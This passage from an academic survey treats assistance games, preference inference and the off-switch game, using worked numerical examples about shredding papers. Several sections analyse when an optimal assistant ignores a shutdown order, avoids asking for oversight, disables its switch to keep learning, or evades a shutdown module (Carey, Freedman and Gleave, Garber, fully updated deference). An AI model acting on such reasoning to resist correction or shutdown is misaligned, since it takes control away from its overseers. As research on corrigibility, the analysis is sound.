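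A lexicographic utility still ranks every pair of programs, so a best program exists. The designer only has to replace the number U with an ordered list of numbers. However, even a tiny probability of violating the first priority outweighs everything below it. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not kill and refuses to drive to fetch coffee because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because it is clear and its consequences are easier to model. They leave the practical implementation of such utilities to future work.

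### Preferences that change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences when they need them. A person first evaluates the options by standards such as health or honesty, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing can change over time and with context, so someone may want one thing as a parent and another as an employee.

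Even in the variant of the assistance game that draws a new θ for every round, each round has only one θ. Scoring is harder when an earlier and a later θ apply to the same event. If the owner has the papers shredded in spring and regrets it in autumn, the same history scores 10 by the spring objective and −10 by the autumn one. Scoring by the later objective would also reward manipulation, because an assistant could persuade the owner that the papers don't matter, shred them and score 10.

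Russell discusses preference change and antisocial preferences as problems for his approach, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. His definition partly addresses preference change, because a preference about the entire future can include a preference about how one's own wishes should develop. The owner in spring may therefore object to manipulation, but the owner's preferences in autumn still don't count toward the score.

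Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather judge an assistant by standards for its role, which should be negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general assistant, the performance measure U would describe what a good assistant does, which people can at least partly write down. But a good assistant helps people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. The assistant must therefore still infer people's goals from their behavior.

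### One behaviour, many objectives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what a person values. They describe a person by an unknown reward function R, which represents what the person values, and an unknown planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and different pairs of p and R can produce the same behaviour.

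Suppose the owner shreds every old paper that arrives. At least three explanations fit.

| How the owner chooses | What the owner values | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally, taking the best option | Space (R) | Shred the remaining papers |
| Anti-rationally, taking the worst option | The opposite (−R) | Keep the remaining papers |
| By fixed habit, whatever the reward | Nothing (zero reward) | Anything, since nothing matters |

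Observing more of a person's behaviour does not reveal their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and every possible reward function still fits equally well, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. If all of them remain possible, then for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

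When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The habit explanation adds only an instruction to behave this way regardless of reward, so it is among the simplest. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the true one, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols.

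The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the case against simplicity doesn't depend on this argument. If R and −R are about equally simple, an assistant cannot use simplicity to choose which one to serve.

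*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that discusses the paper, compares the problem with physics, where no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. This hardly matters to a physicist, who can use either theory to predict, but it matters to an assistant, which has to act on the objective as well as predict behaviour. If the designer's prior gives the anti-rational explanation one chance in a hundred against the rational one, the odds will be the same after a lifetime of observation.

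A sensible prior makes anti-rational owners very improbable, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this prior must come from something other than behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough.

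### Boltzmann-rational choice

The most common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones, with

P(c) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c),

where c is an option and β measures how rational the person is. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person chooses the best option almost every time.

With β = 0.5 and the original scores in the office example, an owner who wants space shreds with probability 0.88, scans with probability 0.12 and boxes with probability 0.006. An owner who wants the papers shreds about four times in 100,000. The first owner is therefore about 21,000 times more likely to shred than the second, so the assistant can be nearly certain of θ after seeing the owner shred once.

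The formula resolves the ambiguity by assuming that β is positive, which rules out the anti-rational owner in advance. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the utility, so a person with a negative β and utility −U behaves exactly like one with a positive β and utility U. The formula also rules out an owner who values nothing and acts from habit, because under it someone who values nothing chooses at random.

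In the Boltzmann-rational model, people's mistakes are random, but real people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the owner wants space but always boxes papers out of habit. Under the model's formula, an owner who wants the papers is about 157 times more likely to box them than one who wants space. An assistant that starts 90 per cent sure that the owner wants space will be about 95 per cent sure that the owner wants the papers after seeing them boxed once, and almost certain after seeing it twice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes like this distort the inference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a model of random error leaves out framing effects, loss aversion and many other systematic biases.

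### The person as a bounded-optimal program

A designer could list the known biases and model each one, but the list would contain only what psychologists have found so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource rationality, the idea that much seemingly irrational behaviour makes good use of limited computation. They treat bounded optimality as another name for this idea. The person then has an architecture too, and H is no longer an arbitrary rule. It is approximately

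H_θ = the program that scores highest on U_θ among all programs the person's brain can run.

Psychologists have explained several biases as the result of using limited time and computation well. Habits let people act without much planning when time is short. An exaggerated fear of extreme events can result from a sensible way of sampling a few possible outcomes. Researchers can also use this approach to predict errors and then test whether people make them. For an assistant, the approach implies that decisions made after long deliberation are better evidence of θ than hasty ones.

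Resource rationality also explains people's failure to cure cancer, the example from Russell's grant project. Perhaps no program that human brains can run would find a cure quickly. If so, even people who care a great deal about a cure would be expected to fail, and the effort they put into research is better evidence of how much they care.

Resource rationality rules out the anti-rational owner because a brain that can reliably find the worst option can find the best one with the same effort, by reversing the last comparison. An anti-rational program is never the best one a brain can run. The habit explanation also fails if thinking and acting count against a program, since the best program for someone who values nothing would then be to do nothing.

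But computational limits are no evidence against another of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, in which the owner values doing whatever the owner does, with a reward of 1 for each actual action and 0 for any alternative. Such an owner is perfectly rational. Resource rationality restricts how people choose but not what they value, so a designer also needs assumptions about which objectives are plausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that objectives too complex for a person to compute are less plausible, but this objective is easy to compute. They claim only that their approach may avoid the problem of unidentifiable preferences.

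Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the approach and doubted it. If evolution shaped human decision-making for an ancestral environment, human biases may be optimal for evolution's goals, which certainly differ from human goals. They also thought the approach would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. A designer could avoid the first objection by assuming that people adapt their own thinking to their own goals during their lives. The designer would then need to know enough about what human brains can compute to distinguish an owner who cannot face sorting the papers from one who wants to keep them.

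### Learning biases along with objectives

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, AAAI 2023) presents an assistant that learns a person's objective and biases at the same time. The designer must supply a family of possible biases, but does not need a theory of why people have them. The assistant starts with a prior over both the objective and the bias, recommends an action at each step, and updates its beliefs when it sees what the person does. It models the person as first making a Boltzmann-rational choice of action, based on a possibly mistaken view of the problem, and then making another Boltzmann-rational choice between that action and the recommended one.

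In the first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit. They differed in which topics interested them and how much they minded admission fees. About half also had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, once people had made 18 or more decisions, those with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than those with any of the alternatives. The alternatives included planning alone and handing the planning over to a machine that had first watched the person or asked questions.

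De Peuter and Kaski also tested assistants that assumed either that everyone had the bias or that nobody did. After 11 decisions, the assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better than both. Its estimates of the objective were only slightly better than those of the machines that took over, and De Peuter and Kaski did not think this small difference explained its advantage over them. They gave more weight to the fact that people can ignore bad advice, whereas a machine in control carries out its own mistakes.

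In the second experiment, simulated managers decided how much of each of three products a business should make over 50 periods. Some overestimated demand and others underestimated it. In 20 runs, managers on their own averaged a score of 123.7, and managers with advice averaged 185.5. A machine that inferred the objective from watching and then took over scored at most 165.6. Even a machine that was given the true objective and made every decision itself scored only 187.6.

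These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the possible biases did not include anti-rationality or empty habits. With biases restricted in this way, different combinations of objective and bias usually lead to different behaviour, so an assistant can tell many of them apart. The assistant also had the correct model of how the simulated people chose, and only had to learn its parameters. De Peuter and Kaski did not test an assistant with the wrong model of how people choose, and they think it unlikely that anyone could build a perfect model of a person.

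## When deferring to a person is optimal

The people in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments could ignore the assistant's advice, which protected them from its mistakes. An assistant that acts on its own can remove this protection, for instance by shredding papers before their owner can object. It may seem to have a reason to do so, because a machine can hardly achieve any objective once switched off, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that an assistant will still leave the final decision to the person if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to decide well.

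### The off-switch game

The game has one round. The assistant is considering an action, such as shredding a box of old papers, and has three options. It can act at once, which gives the person no chance to intervene. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the person, with a switched-off assistant counting as zero. Here U is a single number. It depends on θ, so the person knows it, while the assistant only has beliefs about it. If E stands for the average over those beliefs, acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. A person who decides correctly lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

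E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the assistant thinks U could turn out either positive or negative.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the papers being worthless, in which case shredding them is worth 10. It assigns the remaining 0.2 to the owner needing them, in which case shredding them is worth −20.

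| Assistant's choice | Papers worthless (0.8) | Papers needed (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected harm that the owner prevents (0.2 × 20).

The assistant needs no special instruction to respect the off switch and no reward for being switched off. It benefits from the switch because the person knows U and decides by U whether to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem of decision theory, which says that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The result therefore depends on four conditions: the assistant has something to learn, the person decides reliably, waiting does no harm, and the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

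### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the papers are worthless or not. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only when the owner's error rate, e, is below one third. It is worth 6.8 if the owner errs one time in ten. If the owner chooses at random, waiting is worth 2, and the assistant would do just as well if a random event triggered the switch half the time.

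Bayes' rule explains the threshold. The assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the papers are worthless. If an owner who errs a third of the time objects, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the expected value of shredding is exactly zero. If the owner errs more often than that, shredding has a positive expected value even after an objection, so the owner's decision would not change what the assistant does.

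A more confident assistant tolerates fewer mistakes by the person. If the probability that the papers are worthless is 0.99 instead of 0.8, waiting is better only while e is below about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is very clear, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, so the car should not offer them an off switch.

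People usually take more care when a mistake would be costly. If the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, the owner wrongly keeps worthless papers 27 per cent of the time but wrongly gives up needed ones only 12 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that covers such cases. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

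gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. The first term is what the assistant gains because the person approves good actions more often than bad ones. The second term is what the assistant would lose from overrides if they were unrelated to U, where an override is a decision against what the assistant would have done alone. Waiting can be optimal only if approval becomes more likely, on average, as U rises.

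Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the Boltzmann model of error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. In their version, U is randomly positive or negative and only the person learns which, as in the example of the papers.

If people make mistakes, an assistant that always obeys is not optimal. Hadfield-Menell shows in his dissertation that an assistant can outperform the person it assists only by sometimes deviating from their orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites similar work by Milli and colleagues, in which an assistant that acts on the preferences it infers can do better than one that follows instructions literally.

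### How uncertain the assistant should be

An assistant certain that U is 10 gains nothing by waiting, even if its owner never errs. If the owner errs with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so the assistant has a reason to disable the switch whenever e is above zero.

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the person never errs and the assistant's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 4. The gain from waiting is about 3.05 if the standard deviation is 12, as in the papers' example, about 0.91 if it is 6, and about 0.13 if it is 3.

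In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, customers did best on average when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The same action was worth different amounts to different customers, and each customer gave the assistant a noisy estimate of U. The designer could make the assistant treat the estimate as noisier than it was. This strengthened the assistant's incentive to wait, but it also made the assistant rely less on what the customer had told it. Excess uncertainty did more damage when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because it then had to work out which one to propose.

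Uncertainty is also not sufficient for deference. Neth (2025) gives two reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*: the assistant might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. For example, an assistant that ranks its options by their worst score need not value learning. If there is any chance that the owner errs, waiting and acting both have a worst score of −20. Switching off guarantees 0, so the assistant switches itself off without asking.

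### The price of waiting

If waiting lowers the payoff by c, it is worth 8 − 12e − c. With an owner who errs one time in ten, waiting beats acting only while c is below 2.8. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to asking the person and to the person's effort. If the person is asked and trusts the assistant, the pair loses the penalty for asking. If the person steps in, the pair gains only if the correction is worth more than both penalties combined.

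*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household assistant that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games, and a machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) This assistant would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

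Freedman and Gleave also point out that people judge a single small action more reliably than a long plan. An assistant could therefore reduce the person's errors by asking about each step separately, but longer plans would then require more questions. An assistant that accounts for the burden of these questions will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking.

The original game also ends after one decision. Suppose instead that it lasts for 100 rounds, and that the assistant can take either of two actions, one worth −1 to the person and the other worth 1, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one and the person tells it to switch off. Switching off would end the game, but an assistant that stays on and does nothing for the rest of the round can propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave show that the optimal assistant therefore ignores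 the order.

One repair is to let the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. If the person still orders a shutdown, the assistant can infer that nothing it could do is worth doing. The repair works only if the person reliably chooses correctly between "wait" and shutdown.

### What only the assistant knows

In the original game, the person knows everything the assistant knows and also knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and let each player have private information. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files, and the assistant writes code to do it. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The code is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which.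 Running it has these payoffs for both players:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 has an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 5 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the person decides as before. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, because people with version 1.0 no longer refuse legacy code that would have worked. The optimal assistant therefore avoids oversight half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has the same objective as the person.

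The assistant can remedy this by reporting the type of code when it asks. The person can then decide correctly in all four cases, and an assistant that always waits averages 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is optimal if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows.

Giving the person some of the missing information can make the optimal assistant ask less often. In a variant of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code. If the person sees only the first digit, the optimal assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the whole version number, the optimal assistant stops asking about one type of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The better-informed person agrees on version 1.1 and refuses on version 1.0.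 Both decisions are right for one type of code and wrong for the other, so the assistant does better not to ask about the second type.

A person may also infer nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep the person less informed. They also warn that a policy that maximises the payoff need not be desirable, since there might be no payoff function that fully captures what the person wants.

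### When the assistant has learned all it can

Waiting is valuable because the person knows something the assistant does not. Suppose the assistant could find out by reading the owner's letters whether the owner needs the papers. It would then shred only worthless papers and achieve 8 without asking, compared with 8 − 12e if it asked. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that an assistant with another source of the same information might prefer to disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

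The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Blogger Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the argument and prints an exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky. In Alexander's example, an assistant assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.

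The assistant now has two theories left, and if it picked one, it would be right about half the time. It would do better to let people take over, provided they would achieve more than half of what is possible. But it would do better still to resist, find out which theory is right and act on it. Since the assistant can foresee this, it has a reason to resist even before it learns more.

If the assistant ends up with the right objective, the person loses little when it stops deferring, but it may become confident of the wrong one. Suppose the owner does need the papers, but the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that they are worthless and believes that owners err one time in a hundred. When the owner objects, the assistant's confidence falls only to about 91 per cent. It treats the objection as a mistake and still expects shredding to be worth about 7.3. In a comment on his article with Freedman,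 Gleave imagines an assistant that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and attributes every request for chocolate to a bias.

Russell replied that an assistant could become certain of a very bad objective only if its prior had ruled out all the better ones. An assistant with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Staying on to observe would itself be an action with uncertain effects, so the off-switch argument would apply to it too, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless. Russell added that people would be far better off with an assistant whose objective was wrong by 0.1 per cent than with no assistant.

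Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. He thinks a correct learning rule would produce an assistant that needed no correction, but still not one that accepted it. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether an assistant can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

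Armstrong and Mindermann's result partly supports Yudkowsky here. Behaviour alone cannot identify the true objective, so an assistant can settle on a wrong average even though its prior includes the true objective. The result does not show that this average would be disastrous. Yudkowsky bases that claim on his judgement of currently known learning rules and offers no proof of it.

### Assistants with wrong models

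Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which the assistant's model is wrong from the start. In his basic example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is 2 or −50, and another is always worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant believes the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers that action whatever the person says and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the error is present and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each and can raise the average by no more than 1.9, so it is negative whatever orders the person gives.

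An off switch does not help if the faulty assistant decides for itself whether to obey it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the assistant has correct beliefs about U. Carey then considers an assistant whose program forces it to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and use the switch if the assistant disobeys. This yields 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

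But if the faulty assistant can avoid situations where the switch works, it will do so, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tries a reward for shutting down equal to what the assistant would otherwise have received. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases that reward even slightly.

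Checking the assistant's predictions is also an incomplete safeguard. Milli and colleagues proposed that the assistant should first follow orders for a fixed number of steps, and keep following them if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey imagines an assistant whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever.

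Gleave replied that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He also said that, to his knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never claimed to have solved the cases Carey describes. Carey's objection is that people need an off switch precisely when something else has gone wrong, so the switch should not depend on the prior and the reward function being right. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or evade it.

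### Deference as a calculation or as a rule

In the off-switch game, the assistant defers to the person when its beliefs and the payoffs give waiting the highest expected value, so its program doesn't need a rule about the switch. It stops deferring when waiting is no longer the best option because it has learned more, expects the person to err more often, or would lose too much by waiting.

A program can also defer without calculating anything, as a vacuum cleaner does when someone presses its button. Other systems fall between these extremes because their training or utility function favours deference. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the assistant asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it is uncertain about θ. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives deference its own term in the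 utility function and ranks it above the task, much as Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience. He proves that the resulting assistant is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown, continued human autonomy and no harm to the user.

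Bounded optimality does not favour either kind of program in itself, because a program's score depends only on the histories it produces. What matters is how much better the histories become when the program calculates, and what the calculation costs. Suppose the assistant faces the decision about the papers again and again. Nine times in ten the owner is attentive and errs with probability 0.1, so waiting is worth 6.8. One time in ten the owner is distracted and decides at random, so waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4. The average scores are

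- 4 for a program that always acts,
- 6.32 for a program that always waits,
- 6.52, before any cost of calculation, for a program that works out each time whether to wait.

The calculation is therefore worth 0.2 per decision. If it delays the machine or takes up memory needed for other work, and the resulting loss is more than 0.2, the program that always waits is the best of the three. On a faster machine the loss may be less than 0.2, and the best program then sometimes overrides the owner.

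A bounded-optimal program contains a rule to defer to a person if deferring is best in most of the situations it will meet and if trying to recognise the exceptions would make it perform worse overall. The rule can include exceptions that are easy to recognise and in which deferring would do serious harm. For example, a self-driving car's program might defer to its passengers unless they are toddlers travelling alone.

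Designers may also want the rule to protect against their own mistakes. In Carey's example, a forced shutdown raises the average from below zero to 0.9. But bounded optimality cannot provide this protection if the mistake is in the performance measure. If the measure wrongly favours shredding, letting the owner stop it would lower the program's score. The designer then has to impose the rule by admitting only programs that contain the shutdown module. Even among those, the highest-scoring program may avoid situations where the module works.

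## When asking about preferences is optimal

An assistant that announces a plan and waits for the person's decision learns whether the person prefers that plan to inaction. It can often learn more by asking a question before it has a plan. A preference query is any action the assistant takes to learn about θ, including direct questions and proposals made partly to see how the person reacts. Every query takes some of the person's time, and many have answers that would not change what the assistant does, so the best program has to be selective.

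### The value of a query

Suppose the owner wants the old papers either shredded (θ1) or boxed (θ2). The assistant scores 10 if it does what the owner wants and −10 if it does the opposite, and it gives θ1 a probability of 0.7. If it acts on this belief, it shreds the papers, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. If it asks first and the owner answers truthfully, it scores 10 whatever the answer is. Subtracting 2 for the owner's time and trouble leaves 8.

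The value of a query is the expected score after the answer, minus the expected score without it, minus the cost of asking:

value of a query = E_answer[max_x E(U_θ(x) | answer)] − max_x E(U_θ(x)) − cost.

Here x stands for the actions open to the assistant, and the first term averages over the answers it expects. The question about the papers has a value of 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). If there is no penalty for asking, a question never has a negative value, and the same is true of any other information obtained without penalty.

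The same question can stop being worth asking for several reasons. If the probability of θ1 rises above 0.9, shredding at once has an expected score above 8, which is the expected score from asking. If the stakes are a tenth as large, so that the scores are 1 and −1, the answer improves the expected score by only 0.6, less than the 2 that asking subtracts. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected score from asking is 10 − 20e − 2, which exceeds the 4 expected from acting without asking only when e is below 0.2.

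Some designers instead have the assistant ask whichever question most reduces its uncertainty, until it is confident enough or has used up a fixed number of questions. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Learning whether the owner wants the papers shredded removes about 0.88 bits, while learning which of eight equally likely composers the owner likes best removes 3 bits, so an assistant that maximised information would ask about composers first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this standard ignores both how much the answer helps with the task and the burden of asking.

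### Questions as ordinary actions

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance games with systems that learn a reward function first and then act on it. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described a reward-learning system as having two modules, one to work out what people want and another to do it. He said the idea of assistance came from earlier work, including the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and that his own paper set out to explain why he liked the model.

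In an assistance game, asking is one of the actions the assistant can choose at any step, alongside shredding and boxing. Shah and co-authors derive from this that an optimal assistant asks only questions whose answers affect a decision, and asks them when they become relevant. Until then, it acts in ways that suit every likely answer.

Suppose that shredded paper can go into the compost or the recycling, and the assistant doesn't know which the owner prefers. If the first module has to deliver a complete objective before the second one starts, it must ask about this at the outset, although the answer will be useless if the owner wants the papers boxed. With a penalty of 1 per question, the assistant then incurs a penalty of 1 every time. If it instead asks only after the owner has chosen shredding, which happens 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7. The difference grows with the number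 of details. If a task has a hundred details and each matters one time in a hundred, an assistant that waits asks one question on average instead of a hundred.

Now suppose the owner is out for an hour, and the staples have to come out whether the papers are for shredding or for boxing. The assistant can remove them while it waits, because doing so helps equally under θ1 and θ2, while shredding early would make the owner's answer useless. It therefore doesn't need a rule telling it to keep busy with harmless work.

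### An objective that arrives late

Sometimes the assistant cannot ask but knows that it will learn the objective later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistance game of this kind. The assistant starts with an imperfect objective, called a proxy, and learns the true objective at a later time step. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), specifies that the assistant has no other way to learn about the objective before then.

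The earlier result about an assistant that can learn nothing applies until the objective arrives, so the assistant can use the average reward during that period. From then on it does whatever is best for the true θ. Leaving out discounting, its expected score is therefore

(average reward before the objective arrives) + Σ_θ P(θ) V_θ(s),

where s is the state of the world when the objective arrives and V_θ(s) is the best score still achievable from that state if the objective is θ. The second term is high if s leaves the assistant able to do well under many of the likely objectives. Turner and colleagues accordingly show that the optimal assistant trades the proxy reward off against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

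Suppose the owner will say tomorrow what should happen to the papers, and waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Shredding them today is worth 4. Leaving them alone until tomorrow is worth 9 after that reduction, as it was for program d, and is better than shredding them today as long as waiting reduces the value by less than 6.

The game was meant to explain a family of methods that penalise an AI system for side effects, roughly how much of a mess it makes. Researchers had not agreed on which problem these methods solve. The dissertation suggests that a side effect is bad if it reduces the value achievable under the true reward function, which is still unknown. Turner and colleagues also tested their formulation in two small grid worlds, where they knew the true objective and could score the results against it.

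How much the assistant preserves depends on its prior. If it gave θ1 a probability of 0.97, shredding today would be worth 9.4, and it would shred the papers without waiting. The assistant does not protect objectives that its prior excludes.

### Asking in place of computing

The value of a question depends on the assistant's beliefs, the stakes and the person, and it can also depend on the assistant's computer. Suppose the office records contain enough evidence to work out θ exactly, but the calculation takes twelve seconds and the assistant has ten seconds to act. An assistant that misses the deadline scores 0. The other figures are unchanged.

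| Program | Score on the original machine | Score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Shred at once | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 8 | 8 |
| Infer θ from the records, then act | 0 | 10 |

The bounded-optimal program asks the owner on the original machine but never on the faster one, where the calculation takes six seconds. The owner, the records, the prior and the performance measure are the same in both cases. A perfectly rational assistant would not ask on either machine, because it would see at once what the records imply. Asking is optimal on the original machine only because that machine is slow, and the owner loses 2 by being asked.

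The comparison resembles the theory of the value of computation that Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time it takes. The formula for a query is the same, with the person's answer in place of the computation's result. On the original machine, inferring θ from the records has a value of 0 − 4 = −4, and asking has a value of 4. On the faster machine, inferring θ has a value of 6. Once the assistant has inferred θ, asking has a value of −2, because there is nothing left to learn and the question still incurs a loss of 2.

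Asking a question can give the assistant new evidence, while computation can only work out what its existing evidence implies. If the records contained nothing about the owner's wishes, no amount of computing speed could replace asking.

Comparing the two values also takes time, so, as with deference, a program with a fixed rule, such as asking whenever the records exceed a hundred pages, may score higher than one that makes the comparison each time.

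Asymptotic bounded optimality cannot settle whether to ask, however, because it ignores constant factors in speed. Suppose the records and the deadline grew together, so that the calculation always took 1.2 times as long as the deadline allowed. The program that infers θ would miss every deadline on the actual machine, but it would still count as asymptotically bounded-optimal because it would get the full score on a machine twice as fast.

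### Language models that decide whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the value of a query as a decision rule for language models. They treat a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is what the user means by an ambiguous request. The shared reward is the quality of the final result, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and receive wrong results. Their program, REVOIR, keeps a short list of possible meanings, and a language model rates how well each one fits the conversation. The program then drafts several questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks the best question only if the estimate, minus the penalties, is higher than the value of acting at once.

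One test used ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, programs that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty answered about as well as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many.

In another test, the assistants planned cooking tasks in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so the penalty can hardly explain why REVOIR asked so few questions. It presumably estimated that most further questions would make little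 difference to the plan.

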